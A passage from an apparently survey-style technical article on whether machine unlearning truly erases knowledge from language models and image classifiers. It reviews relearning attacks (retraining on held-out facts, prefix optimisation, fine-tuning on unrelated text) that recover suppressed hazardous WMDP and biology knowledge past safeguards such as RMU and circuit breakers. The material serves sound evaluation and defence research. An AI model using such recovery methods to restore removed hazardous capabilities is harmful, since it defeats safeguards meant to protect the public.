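Other results favour faster learning as the explanation for savings. *Explaining Savings for Visuomotor Adaptation* (Zarahn, Weston and colleagues, 2008) found savings even after a long spell of normal practice, when both processes should have returned to zero. A model with fixed learning rates couldn't produce that result. *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning* (Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues, 2014) proposed that people remember errors they have experienced and correct more strongly when those errors return. In the savings formula, f could then be zero while ν′ is larger than ν.

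Later experiments complicated both accounts. *Savings upon Re-Aiming in Visuomotor Adaptation* (Morehead, Qasim and colleagues, 2015) traced savings to better choices about where to aim, which may mean that people remember a strategy. *Reexposure to a Sensorimotor Perturbation Produces Opposite Effects on Explicit and Implicit Learning Processes* (Avraham, Morehead and colleagues, 2021) found that the automatic part of adaptation was weaker the second time.

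If language models have something like a memory for errors, past training might help a model relearn particular material faster without leaving it with the answers. Comparing the model with a never-exposed reference wouldn't distinguish this from retained answers, because the reference would lack both the answers and the extra speed. Testing it on facts held out of the retraining is a better check, because faster learning can't produce answers that the model has no way to learn.

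### Recovery that new learning can't easily explain

Reacquisition is least able to explain the recovery of facts that the relearning data neither contain nor imply. Deeb and Roger tested three sets of facts from pretraining: historical dates, general knowledge and the filtered WMDP questions. When unlearning did little damage to other knowledge, the recovery rate on held-out facts was at least 88% for every method. This is far above the 5.8% for genetic identifiers, although Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by guessing.

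In Deeb and Roger's experiments with random birthdays, one invented person's birth year can't be inferred from another's. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on held-out people after training on the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Deeb and Roger then built a model in which the facts were present but hidden. They taught it the birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and training on other people's birthdays brought it back to 83%. Relearning can therefore uncover retained facts that the training data couldn't have taught. But because Deeb and Roger hid these facts on purpose, the result doesn't show that ordinary unlearning hides facts in the same way.

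When Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to the whole model, the recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Someone who sees fast recovery as easy reacquisition could instead argue that real facts come back because of their connections to other facts, which random birthdays lack.

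Historical dates do have such connections. Suppose a model has lost the year of the first Moon landing but still knows that President Nixon telephoned the astronauts and that he took office in January 1969. If the options are 1961, 1965, 1969 and 1973, it can rule out the first two. Training on other dates might simply prompt it to reason this way. In that case the weights would still contain information about the answer, but not a stored copy of the date.

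Deeb and Roger's results provide some evidence against this explanation. When they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered the historical dates. If the model had really lost that much other knowledge, reconstructing the dates should have been harder. But the retain-set knowledge may only have been suppressed, and retraining could have restored it along with the dates. The control with a model that had never learned the facts covered only the birthdays, so it doesn't measure how many historical dates a model could infer from its remaining knowledge.

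## Could the answers have come from the relearning data?

If the relearning data state or imply the lost answers, a model can learn them again, and its recovery is no evidence about what its weights held before. To exclude this explanation, Deeb and Roger measure accuracy on facts that the relearning data leave out. They don't use relearning time, the older measure, because it lacks a baseline when a reference model that was never exposed to the facts is too expensive to pretrain. Developers can also make a model slow to fine-tune, which increases relearning time without removing any knowledge.

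### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The tester randomly splits a list of unrelated facts the model has learned into two parts, T for training and V for validation. The developer applies unlearning to both. The tester then retrains the model on T alone and measures its accuracy on V, which Deeb and Roger call retraining on T, or RTT. The unlearning treated both parts alike, so if retraining weakens a general tendency to withhold the facts in T, it should weaken it for V as well. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay announcing the paper, Roger explains that retraining should make the model "try" to answer, which won't help if the facts are gone from the weights.

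The design follows from defining erasure as I(U(θ); Y) = 0. If a world where the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and one where it was founded in 1949 are equally likely, the answer carries one bit of information. After complete erasure, someone who inspected the weights could name the right year only half the time, averaged over the two worlds. If that average were 80%, the weights would still hold at least 0.28 bits of information about the answer.

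Nobody can retrain a large model again and again in alternative worlds, but a tester can use many facts in the actual one. As long as the answers are practically impossible to guess, the share of facts that the model gets right can stand in for the share of worlds in which it would get a single fact right. Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as

U* = argmin over U of max over Attack of E[accuracy on V of Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ))].

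Here U_{T∪V} is unlearning applied to both parts, Attack_T is any procedure that uses the unlearned weights and T, and E is the average over random splits. The developer looks for the unlearning method that leaves the least to recover, and the tester looks for the attack that recovers the most. High accuracy on V requires that the weights held information about V. Accuracy near chance makes it unlikely that they did but doesn't rule it out, because RTT is only one possible attack.

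The argument depends on T not helping with V. Deeb and Roger require that nobody could realistically guess any one fact from all the others and the rest of the training data. This condition is meant to make the relearning data's contribution, I(D; Y | U(θ)), negligible in the inequality behind the case for latent retention.

### Four sets of facts

An ideal dataset would contain independent facts that the model learned in pretraining, on subjects that developers really want to remove. No dataset fully meets all three requirements, so Deeb and Roger used four different datasets.

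| Set | Facts | How the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major twentieth-century events and their years | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten broad categories, four for T and one for V | Pretraining | The other five categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Filtered questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Educational web text |
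| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU categories |

Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP heavily. They left out chemistry, removed questions that used a shared template to test a skill, and used a numerical similarity measure to discard questions that resembled each other. Of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, 785 remained, enough for five parts of 157. They believe most of the discarded questions were false positives.

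Even after such care, real facts seldom meet the condition completely. One question in Years is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. He succeeded Franco, who died in 1975, so a model that retained the date of Franco's death could answer correctly without having retained the date of the accession. The answer would still have come from the weights, unless T included a question about Franco.

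Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The unlearning data were plain statements that GPT-4o wrote from the questions. For the main results, Deeb and Roger set the unlearning strength so that the model's accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on the 628 multiple-choice questions in T and tested it on the 157 in V.

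They tried six learning rates, each double the one before, and trained for six epochs at each. For every method they kept the rate and epoch that gave the highest accuracy on V, and averaged the results over two choices of V. The sampling error in these averages is at most about 5.5 percentage points. But choosing the best of 36 combinations using the test questions also raises scores, so even a model that guessed at random would probably score somewhat more than 25%.

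### How much came back

The recovery rates of at least 88% on the three pretrained sets are most informative for gradient difference and RMU, because these methods had clearly lowered accuracy before retraining. Training on wrong answers had lowered it less, so retraining had less to recover.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the need to protect other knowledge had stopped the methods from removing the facts. They allowed accuracy on the retain set to fall by 10%, by 30% and without limit. Retraining often recovered the facts even when the unlearning did nothing to protect other knowledge. They also ran RTT on a Zephyr-7B model to which RMU's developers had applied the method themselves, and it recovered most of the model's lost accuracy.

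*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers a different reason for these high rates. It reports 50 unlearning runs on WMDP, each followed by the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning recovered at most the accuracy lost after unlearning began to damage the model's general performance. Damage of as little as 0.1% on the retain set could make unlearning reversible, and the paper attributes the near-total recovery in Deeb and Roger's experiments to the 5% they allowed. It describes this 5% as a limit on the retain loss, but Deeb and Roger limited the fall in accuracy. The 0.1% threshold came from trial and error on these same runs, so it needs confirmation on others.

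If the finding holds, high recovery rates reflect how developers carry out unlearning, and don't mean that pretrained facts are impossible to remove. The finding is also some evidence that the answers didn't come from the fine-tuning data, because the same fine-tuning restored lost accuracy in some runs but not in others. If the data had been teaching the answers, accuracy should have risen past the threshold in every run, unless gentle unlearning somehow makes a model slower to learn.

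### Two models with known contents

A tester can interpret RTT more safely after trying it on a model that certainly lacks the facts and on one that certainly has them. Invented birthdays make both easy to produce. Any model that hasn't trained on the list can serve as a never-exposed reference, so testers don't need to pretrain one. Deeb and Roger retrained such a model on T, and it reached at most 31.2% on V. Choosing the best settings could account for most or all of the gap between that figure and 25%.

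The opposite case is their model with hidden birthdays. The first half of its layers learned the dates, then stayed frozen while unlearning with gradient difference changed the second half. The unlearning could therefore only stop the later layers from using what the earlier ones supplied.

The experiment also made the hiding as selective as possible. The retain set consisted of other invented people's birthdays, so a general refusal to give birthdays would have counted as a failure. After unlearning, the model still answered 82% of questions about these people, compared with 35% about the people in the forget set. Achieving this selectivity took many attempts, whereas retraining on T restored the held-out birthdays quickly and without repeated attempts. RTT can therefore detect suppressed facts even when unlearning hides only certain people's birthdays.

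The reference also makes it possible to correct the recovery rate, which gives a model credit for guessing. Subtracting the control's accuracy removes this credit:

corrected recovery rate = (unlearned − control) / (original − control),

where each term is accuracy on V after the same retraining. Suppose the original model scores 98% and the unlearned one 34% (illustrative numbers), with the measured control of 31.2%. The raw rate is 34/98, or about 35%. The corrected rate is 2.8/66.8, or about 4%. An error of 5.5 points in the unlearned model's accuracy would move the corrected rate by about 8 points, so 4% is indistinguishable from zero. Subtracting a measured control is better than subtracting 25%, because the control's score includes the same upward push from choosing the best settings.

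High recovery rates are less sensitive to the correction. With illustrative accuracies of 70% for the original model and 62% for the unlearned one, the raw rate is 89%. A control accuracy of 31.2% would lower it to 79%, and one of 50% would lower it to 60%. The rate would fall to zero only if a model that had never learned the facts scored 62% after training on other, supposedly unrelated facts. Deeb and Roger measured the control only for birthdays, so the true correction for the pretrained sets is unknown, but it would have to be very large to account for the result.

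### How much information the answers require

A calculation in bits shows more directly why independent data can't produce such scores. When four options are equally likely, knowing the answer takes two bits. A model with accuracy a must have at least

2 − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3

bits of information about each answer on average, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). The minimum applies when the errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, and any other pattern of errors implies more. For an accuracy of 80%, the calculation is 2 − 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.96 bits per question.

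| Accuracy on four options | Minimum information per question | Where this accuracy occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 bits | Blind guessing |
| 31.2% | 0.01 bits | Never-exposed reference after RTT |
| 35% | 0.04 bits | Model with hidden birthdays after unlearning |
| 80% | 0.96 bits | The worked example |
| 83% | 1.07 bits | Model with hidden birthdays after RTT |
| 98% | 1.83 bits | Model with hidden birthdays before unlearning |

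Before retraining, the answers of the model with hidden birthdays gave almost no information about the correct birth years. After retraining, each answer gave more than one bit. The birth years were randomly generated, so those in T contain no information about those in V, and the weights must have held at least that much information before retraining. The calculation is less exact for historical dates, because general knowledge may rule out an option or two, which would make the initial uncertainty less than two bits.

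Relearning data could easily hold enough bits in total. Answering 157 held-out questions at 80% accuracy requires about 151 bits, and the answers to the 628 questions in T contain 1,256 bits. But those bits are about other facts. The difference between how many bits there are and what they are about matters for an argument by Feng and colleagues, who counted the bits in a different kind of test. Łucki and colleagues had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP to nearly 55% by adding a prefix of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt. An algorithm had optimised the prefix on fewer than ten examples. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a prefix can encode about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers would need about 1,430, so the prefix itself might have supplied them.

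By the formula above, 55% accuracy needs only 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits for 1,300 questions, so the prefix had even more spare capacity than they supposed. But any information about the other questions still had to come from the few examples or from the model whose weights guided the optimisation. To show that a prefix can carry answers, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model to the whole test, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions. This prefix raised the original Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have carried answers from the overfitted weights, or it may simply have made the original model better at multiple-choice questions.

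Feng and colleagues recommend that testers declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. A budget is useful when nobody can guarantee that the facts are independent. Random birthdays are independent, so even a large amount of training data about other people adds no information about the held-out people's birthdays.

### The error in the invented birthdays

In a November 2024 version of their paper, Deeb and Roger reported recovery rates above 88% on all four sets, including the birthdays. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then asked about duplicate names. Some names appeared more than once in the birthday set, with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with new people and repeated the experiments.

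The results for birthdays changed greatly in the revised paper of February 2025, which is the source of the low recovery rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Only RMU still has a high rate. A raw rate below 35% can mean almost no recovery, as the corrected rate shows. The results for the three pretrained sets didn't change, and neither did the conclusion from the model with frozen layers. Deeb and Roger say that the birthdays set contained only a few duplicates, but they don't explain in their note on the correction why these had such a large effect.

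The correction weakens the claim that unlearning never removes facts, but it makes RTT more credible as a test. If RTT always gave high scores, one could suspect that the retraining was supplying the answers. With the correction, the same procedure on the same kind of question gives low scores for two methods and a high score for the third.

Deeb and Roger cite Jain and colleagues' work on wrappers to support their suspicion that fine-tuned facts are more superficial than facts from pretraining. If so, gradient difference could largely reverse the fine-tuning that taught the model the birthdays. Facts from pretraining have no recent training to reverse, so unlearning them would add a new wrapper, which retraining could remove.

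A reader proposed another explanation in an online discussion of the work. Because the birth years are random, the model has to memorise each one separately, which might make them easier to remove cleanly. It might also stop retraining on T from recovering the facts in V. The second possibility is more serious for the test, because RTT could then miss birthdays that are still in the weights.

Roger thought the explanation plausible but noted that recovery was low for birthdays and about equally high for the other three sets. If isolation were what mattered, he argued, recovery should rise from birthdays through Years and WMDP to MMLU, since the exact year of an event is also a rather isolated fact. He added that models can memorise random strings, such as phone numbers, that occur only a few times in pretraining, and he guessed that fine-tuning accounts for most of the difference.

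Two of Deeb and Roger's results show more directly that retraining can recover isolated facts when they are still there. In the model with frozen layers, the birthdays were just as random, and training on some of them brought back others. The same happened in the main experiment on birthdays after unlearning with RMU. These results don't settle whether random facts are easier to remove in the first place. Putting the invented birthdays into the pretraining text could separate the two influences, but Roger noted that planting synthetic facts in pretraining has proved surprisingly hard.

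### Are fine-tuned facts easier to remove?

Newer work on models that process both images and text supports the distinction between pretrained and fine-tuned facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, and on synthetic faces and fictitious landmarks, which they learned in fine-tuning. With the same unlearning method and settings, performance on the fine-tuned examples dropped sharply within the first epoch, while performance on the pretrained ones declined much more slowly.

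They also give a theoretical reason. Someone who wants to remove fine-tuned knowledge can restore the weights from before the fine-tuning, which preserves everything the model knew then. But Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, successfully removing pretrained knowledge must damage some other knowledge.

This evidence is about how fast the answers disappear, and answers that disappear quickly could still have been suppressed. The comparison is also ambiguous in the same way as Deeb and Roger's, because the fine-tuned examples were invented and the pretrained ones were real.

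*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning can partly undo behaviour a model acquired earlier. One of its examples is the return of unlearned capabilities. If later changes to a model are generally easy to reverse, that would explain both why unlearning could remove the birthdays and why retraining could restore the unlearned historical dates.

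Other studies show that the unlearning method matters as well as the origin of the facts. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented facts and found a similar pattern, with almost complete recovery after RMU but much less after gradient difference. Gradient difference directly lowers the probability of the learned text, so it can reverse the fine-tuning. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity and may leave the learned connections intact. But Zhang and colleagues, whose models were also fine-tuned on the news articles and novels they later unlearned, recovered much of that material simply by rounding the weights. So unlearning doesn't always remove fine-tuned facts, even with methods related to gradient ascent.

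Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning methods on facts from pretraining, because invented facts can make a method look more robust than it is. Pretrained facts are also the ones developers need to remove, but testers can guarantee that facts are independent of the relearning data only if they invent them.

### Comparing results between methods

Later studies have adopted RTT but don't all report the same quantity. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtracts accuracy after unlearning from accuracy after retraining and treats a larger difference as worse. That difference depends partly on how well unlearning had hidden the answers. Suppose two unlearned models start at 30% and 50% accuracy and both reach 60% after retraining. Their differences are 30 and 10 points, even though both end up with the same amount of usable information.

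*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes this objection and prefers accuracy on held-out questions after retraining. It compares two methods by saving each model after every epoch of unlearning, applying RTT to each saved copy, and matching copies that had almost the same forget-set accuracy beforehand and comparable general language performance. RTT still recovered less from one method's models than from the other's, on both sets of questions. The calculation in bits also requires held-out accuracy, although a tester needs a control to know how much of it comes from guessing.

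### Knowledge that the test can't reach

RTT requires independent facts, but much of what developers want to remove doesn't take that form. A skill such as programming can't be divided into a T and a V, because practice on one part improves the other. Roger suggests testing for facts the skill relies on, such as the syntax of a programming language. Another participant in the discussion doubted that results for facts would carry over to skills, since networks may learn skills and arbitrary facts through different mechanisms.

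Connected facts cause the same difficulty. Learning part of a body of scientific knowledge or a novel's plot helps with the rest, so a rise in accuracy on V could be ordinary inference from T. Filtering out the connections makes the test valid but narrows what it covers. WMDP-Deduped contains only about a quarter of the biology and cybersecurity questions, and RTT can't show whether a model would rebuild the connected knowledge that the filter excluded.

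RTT can also miss facts that are still in the weights. Deeb and Roger describe a model in which each fact is hidden separately, for example in a different layer. Retraining on T would then uncover the facts in T but leave those in V hidden. The experiment with frozen layers doesn't rule this out, because a single mechanism may have hidden all the selected birthdays. Methods that make fine-tuning difficult could have a similar effect, although Deeb and Roger overcame one of them, RepNoise, by searching a wider range of learning rates.

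## Would a model that never knew the material learn it as fast?

Real facts are seldom fully independent, so a model might work out some held-out facts without ever having learned them. A reference model that never saw the material shows how well a model can do with only guesswork and general skill. The tester gives it the same relearning data, learning rate and test questions as the unlearned model, and counts only the difference between their results as a sign of retained knowledge.

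If the result is a number of training steps, the reference's effort can replace the unknown effort of original learning in the savings formula:

excess savings = (reference steps − unlearned steps) / reference steps.

In the earlier illustrative example, the unlearned model needed 40 steps, so this calculation gave 20% when the reference needed 50 and 90% when it needed 400.

The comparison largely deals with the problem that a learner may be quicker the second time. Let f again be the fraction of the material that survived, and let ν_ref and ν_un be the speeds at which the reference and the unlearned model learn. Under Murre and Chessa's assumption of proportional growth,

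excess savings = 1 − (ν_ref/ν_un)(1 − f).

If the unlearned model and the reference learn equally fast, excess savings equal f, the fraction of the material the unlearned model kept. If unlearning has damaged the model so that it learns at half the reference's speed, it could have kept half the material and still show no excess savings. A model that kept none of the material, but learns this kind of material twice as fast as the reference, would show excess savings of 50%. The reference should therefore match the unlearned model in size, training and general ability, and differ only in never having seen the forget set.

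### Five hundred forgotten images

Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to train the reference model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Their forget set was 500 pictures of airplanes. They trained one network on all the images and a second, starting from the same random weights, on only the other images, the retain set. They then applied unlearning to the first network and fine-tuned both on the retain set for ten epochs.

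Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten images to around 50%, close to the reference's score. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 images, then raised it to nearly 100%, while the reference stayed near 50%. The methods that showed this recovery included SCRUB, circuit breakers (which, like RMU, disturb the network's internal activity) and random relabelling, which trains the network on random labels for the forgotten images.

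The reference matters here because every correct answer in this test was "airplane". Unlearning could have made the network less likely to give that answer, and training on the 4,500 remaining airplanes could have reversed that bias. But the reference had no such bias and still got about half the images wrong. Siddiqui and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 500 images from all ten classes, where a bias toward one label wouldn't help. Many unlearned networks again returned to nearly 100% accuracy, while the reference's accuracy stayed very low. The unlearned networks must have kept information about those images.

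This contrast appeared only because the researchers chose atypical images, using existing scores to find those whose labels were least predictable from the rest of the data. With typical airplanes, the reference scored almost perfectly before any relearning, since a network trained on other airplanes can recognise another ordinary one. That left nothing for a relearning test to measure. Randomly chosen airplanes gave nearly the same result because most images are typical. Atypical images are closer to Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, in that the other examples are little help in predicting the right answer. The atypical airplanes were still partly guessable, since the reference scored 50% and blind guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

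The effect was weaker on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. SCRUB had lowered accuracy on the forgotten images only to 85.7%, compared with 67.5% for the reference. Training on the retain set raised SCRUB's accuracy to 93.4%, while the reference's fell slightly to 63.5%. Most of the final 30-point gap existed before relearning began, so an ordinary accuracy test would have detected it.

On CIFAR-10, membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's predictions whether an image was in its training data, didn't detect what relearning revealed. A simple version scored 51.6% on the SCRUB network and 52.2% on the reference, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Rounding the weights, or quantization, didn't bring the forgotten images back either, unlike in the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Accuracy barely changed until the precision fell to about 8 bits,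 when the network stopped working. So a network may pass the quantization test and still recover after fine-tuning.

### Why the old training images worked best

Siddiqui and colleagues also replaced the retain set with test images the network had never seen. After unlearning with SCRUB, the network then relearned the forgotten images less fully, especially when the relearning data included few or none of them. If the network were simply learning more about airplanes, the new images should have worked at least as well as the retain set.

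Hinton and Plaut's geometric argument may explain the difference. Training on the retain set pulls the weights back towards values that also suited the forget set, whereas training on unfamiliar images pulls them towards a solution that may not suit it. The weaker effect may also be partly due to a smaller variety of images, since CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images and the retain set has 49,500.

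If relearning works by returning the weights to an old solution, networks that have moved further from it should recover less. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this as the Euclidean distance between the original weights θ and the unlearned weights U(θ):

distance = ‖θ − U(θ)‖₂,

which is the square root of the sum of all the squared weight changes. The methods that recovered almost completely had moved the weights only a little. Methods that also shrank the weights during unlearning moved them further and resisted relearning better. The two most resistant methods moved them furthest. One of these added random noise to every weight and then repaired the network on the retain set, while the other directly rewarded distance from the original.

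They also examined the straight path between the two sets of weights,

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ + λU(θ), with λ running from 0 to 1.

For SCRUB, accuracy stayed high along the path between the original and unlearned networks, so both lay in the same region of good solutions. Between the original network and the reference, accuracy collapsed along part of the path, forming a barrier. One new method was designed to create such a barrier and did so, but it left the weights fairly close to the original and resisted relearning less well than the methods that moved them further. Distance from the original weights therefore predicted resistance to relearning better than the presence of a barrier did.

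Distance in weight space can't directly measure information, though. Swapping two hidden units and all their connections moves the weights a long way without changing what the network computes. When the researchers applied their distance-maximising method to a larger network, ResNet-34, without adjusting the method's settings, the network was again vulnerable to relearning.

Even with the more resistant methods, retain-set training raised accuracy on the forgotten images somewhat above the reference's. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, that accuracy was 42%, and retain-set training raised it to 66%. With the noise method, it rose from 46% to 59%, while the reference stayed near 50%. The noise method had therefore removed most of the advantage from earlier exposure, but perhaps not all of it. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images to 86%,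 compared with about 94% for a network that had undergone very light unlearning.

### Matching a model that never knew

An unlearned model usually behaves differently from one that never saw the material, which makes differences in relearning speed hard to interpret. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model until its outputs were almost identical to those of a never-exposed reference model, then tested whether it relearned the material as fast as the reference learned it.

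Their language model had 100 million weights. They trained it on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to be forgotten, and trained the reference model on the English alone. For the arithmetic task, they trained the original model on English text and on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The reference model got extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

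Next they used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's predicted probabilities. The teacher was the reference, p denotes its probabilities and q the student's. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the reference on material from the retain set and the forget set, with a divergence close to zero.

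Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on the forget set for 500 steps, at several learning rates. At every rate, the student that had started from the original weights learned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the reference, while the student that had started from random weights learned at nearly the same speed as the reference.

The two students had the same teacher and almost the same outputs, which leaves their starting weights to explain why one was faster. The original weights must have kept something useful for the forgotten task that didn't show in the model's answers. This is the most direct evidence that a model can behave like a never-exposed model without being equivalent to it.

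The models still differed in how much training they had received. The English-only reference had trained on half as much text as the original model, and the student built from the original had both that model's training and the distillation. More training might make a model faster at learning anything. This is less of a concern in the arithmetic experiment, because the original model and the reference both trained for 1,000 steps, although distillation then gave the students further training. Teaching all three models a language that none of them had seen would show how much of the advantage came from faster learning in general.

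### Facts or skill?

The faster student may have kept general skills rather than particular facts. For the Korean task, Lee and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new Korean text. A model that still has the grammar and common words can quickly become good at this, even if it has lost every particular fact it read in Korean. In the formula above, f could be zero for those facts while ν_un is much larger than ν_ref. Multiplication and division are also skills that apply to new problems, not particular facts.

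Excess savings can't distinguish between these possibilities, nor could they detect a memory for errors. The experiment shows that the weights kept something specific to the forgotten task, but not that they kept particular answers.

The image experiment is more informative because the unlearned networks recovered the labels of particular odd images that were absent from the relearning data, which a reference model with the same general skill couldn't do. The strongest design therefore combines a reference model that never saw the material with held-out items that are hard to guess, as Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment did.

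### When the reference recovers too

Models that never knew the material don't always score low after relearning. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested networks that were supposed to have forgotten a whole class of images, such as horses. An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into a label. The researchers retrained only the last layer, using random points in the space of features instead of images.

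The researchers used the last layer to label these points. They kept the labels of the points it classified most confidently, so that the network wouldn't lose the other classes. They gave the label of the forgotten class to the least confident points, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. They then measured how many real test images of that class the network recognised, and ran the same procedure on reference networks trained without the class.

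The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class. After unlearning, the networks in the last two columns scored between 0% and 3%, and the reference scored 0%. ViT-B/16 is larger than ResNet-18 and has a different design. DELETE is an unlearning method that rules out the forgotten class while preserving the network's predictions for the other classes.

| Network and images | Original | Reference after relearning | Fine-tuned on retain set, after relearning | DELETE after relearning |
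|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 32.7% | 32.0% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 46.7% | 33.5% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 70.2% | 39.4% | 37.8% | 33.8% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 97.8% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 90.9% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 23.3% | 15.1% | 92.7% |
| ViT-B/16, TinyImageNet | 88.0% | 84.6% | 64.0% | 97.0% |

On TinyImageNet, the ViT-B/16 reference model rose from 0% to 84.6% accuracy on the missing class, almost matching the original model. Without this reference, an equally large recovery in an unlearned model would have looked like proof of retained knowledge. The reference probably learned the class so well because features learned from other classes already separate it from the rest. A network that can tell dogs, cows and deer apart has most of the features it needs to recognize horses, so only its last layer has to change.

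To allow for this, Dehghani and colleagues first calculate a relearning score, RS, for each model. It combines the recovery of the forgotten class, F, with the preservation of the others, P:

F = max(0, forgotten-class accuracy after relearning − before),

P = 1 − max(0, accuracy on the other classes before relearning − after),

RS = 2PF / (P + F).

A model scores high only if it regains the class without losing much elsewhere. The researchers then subtract the score of the reference that never saw the same class:

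ΔRS = RS of the unlearned model − RS of the reference.

A high RS with a ΔRS near zero means that the class is easy to learn, whether or not the model has seen it. For ViT-B/16 on TinyImageNet, the average RS is about 0.96 for DELETE and about 0.89 for the reference, a difference of only 0.07. The paper reports a ΔRS of 0.24 for DELETE because it uses the largest value among ten forgotten classes. This is useful for finding the worst case but overstates the typical difference.

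DELETE's 97% is also higher than the 88% the model scored before unlearning. Retained knowledge can hardly explain this increase, so the new last layer must have become biased toward the forgotten label. Accuracy on the other classes fell by about five points, which fits this explanation.

The CIFAR-10 results allow for much more retention. DELETE and the reference both started from 0%, but DELETE recovered to over 90% with both networks, while the reference reached 32.7% with one and 12.4% with the other. Fine-tuning on the retain set showed no average excess over the reference in any row. The same test therefore supports retention for some methods and quick reacquisition for others, and we need the reference to tell them apart.

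The TinyImageNet reference model may have been exposed to the forgotten class. A network like ViT-B/16 is unlikely to reach 88% from that dataset's 100,000 training images alone, so it probably began with weights pretrained on a larger collection. If that collection included the forgotten class, retraining without the class wouldn't have removed it from the features.

These results don't contradict those of Siddiqui and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of knowledge. A model can recognise a new horse by generalising from other animals, but it may need to have seen a strange picture to label it correctly. For a language model, a broad subject such as introductory biology is more like a class of images, and a list of arbitrary dates is more like the atypical pictures, so reference models should do much better on the subject than on the dates.

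### Language models trained on filtered text

The best available references for large language models come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to hazardous biology. They wanted to make models that resist misuse, but a filtered model can also be compared with the unfiltered one as a reference that was never exposed to the removed material.

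They tested knowledge with questions from the biology part of WMDP. Choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology text related to the benchmark, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Models with circuit breakers, a safeguard added after pretraining, lost their resistance more than ten times as quickly. If that ratio refers to the steps needed to reach the same score, the excess savings are above 90%. Supplying all the missing knowledge appears to take more training than the longest run provided.

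These runs used text on the subject, which teaches new facts as well as uncovering retained ones. A second experiment used Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The circuit-breaker models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models were the control missing from the earlier tests with unrelated text. Since the articles taught them nothing that helped with the questions, the circuit-breaker models' recovery must have depended on what they had learned in pretraining.

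The filtered models are also a test of whether general skill is enough for fast relearning. They performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks, and they could answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They could read and use the information but didn't have it in their weights. If a good command of English and general science were enough to learn the missing facts quickly, these models should have done so.

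However, filtering removes more than individual facts. A model that has read little about viruses lacks the field's vocabulary and background as well as the answers. Unlearning might erase the answers but leave that background, which could be enough to make relearning faster. The comparison therefore shows that exposure to the subject leaves something useful in the weights, but part of the difference may come from familiarity with the subject. The second experiment is better evidence that the answers themselves survived, because training on Wikipedia articles that don't mention biology can't turn such familiarity into correct answers.

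A reference model's score can also rise without the model learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to block the correct facts, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. An unlearned model given the same text might improve for the same reason.

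### Errors in the filter

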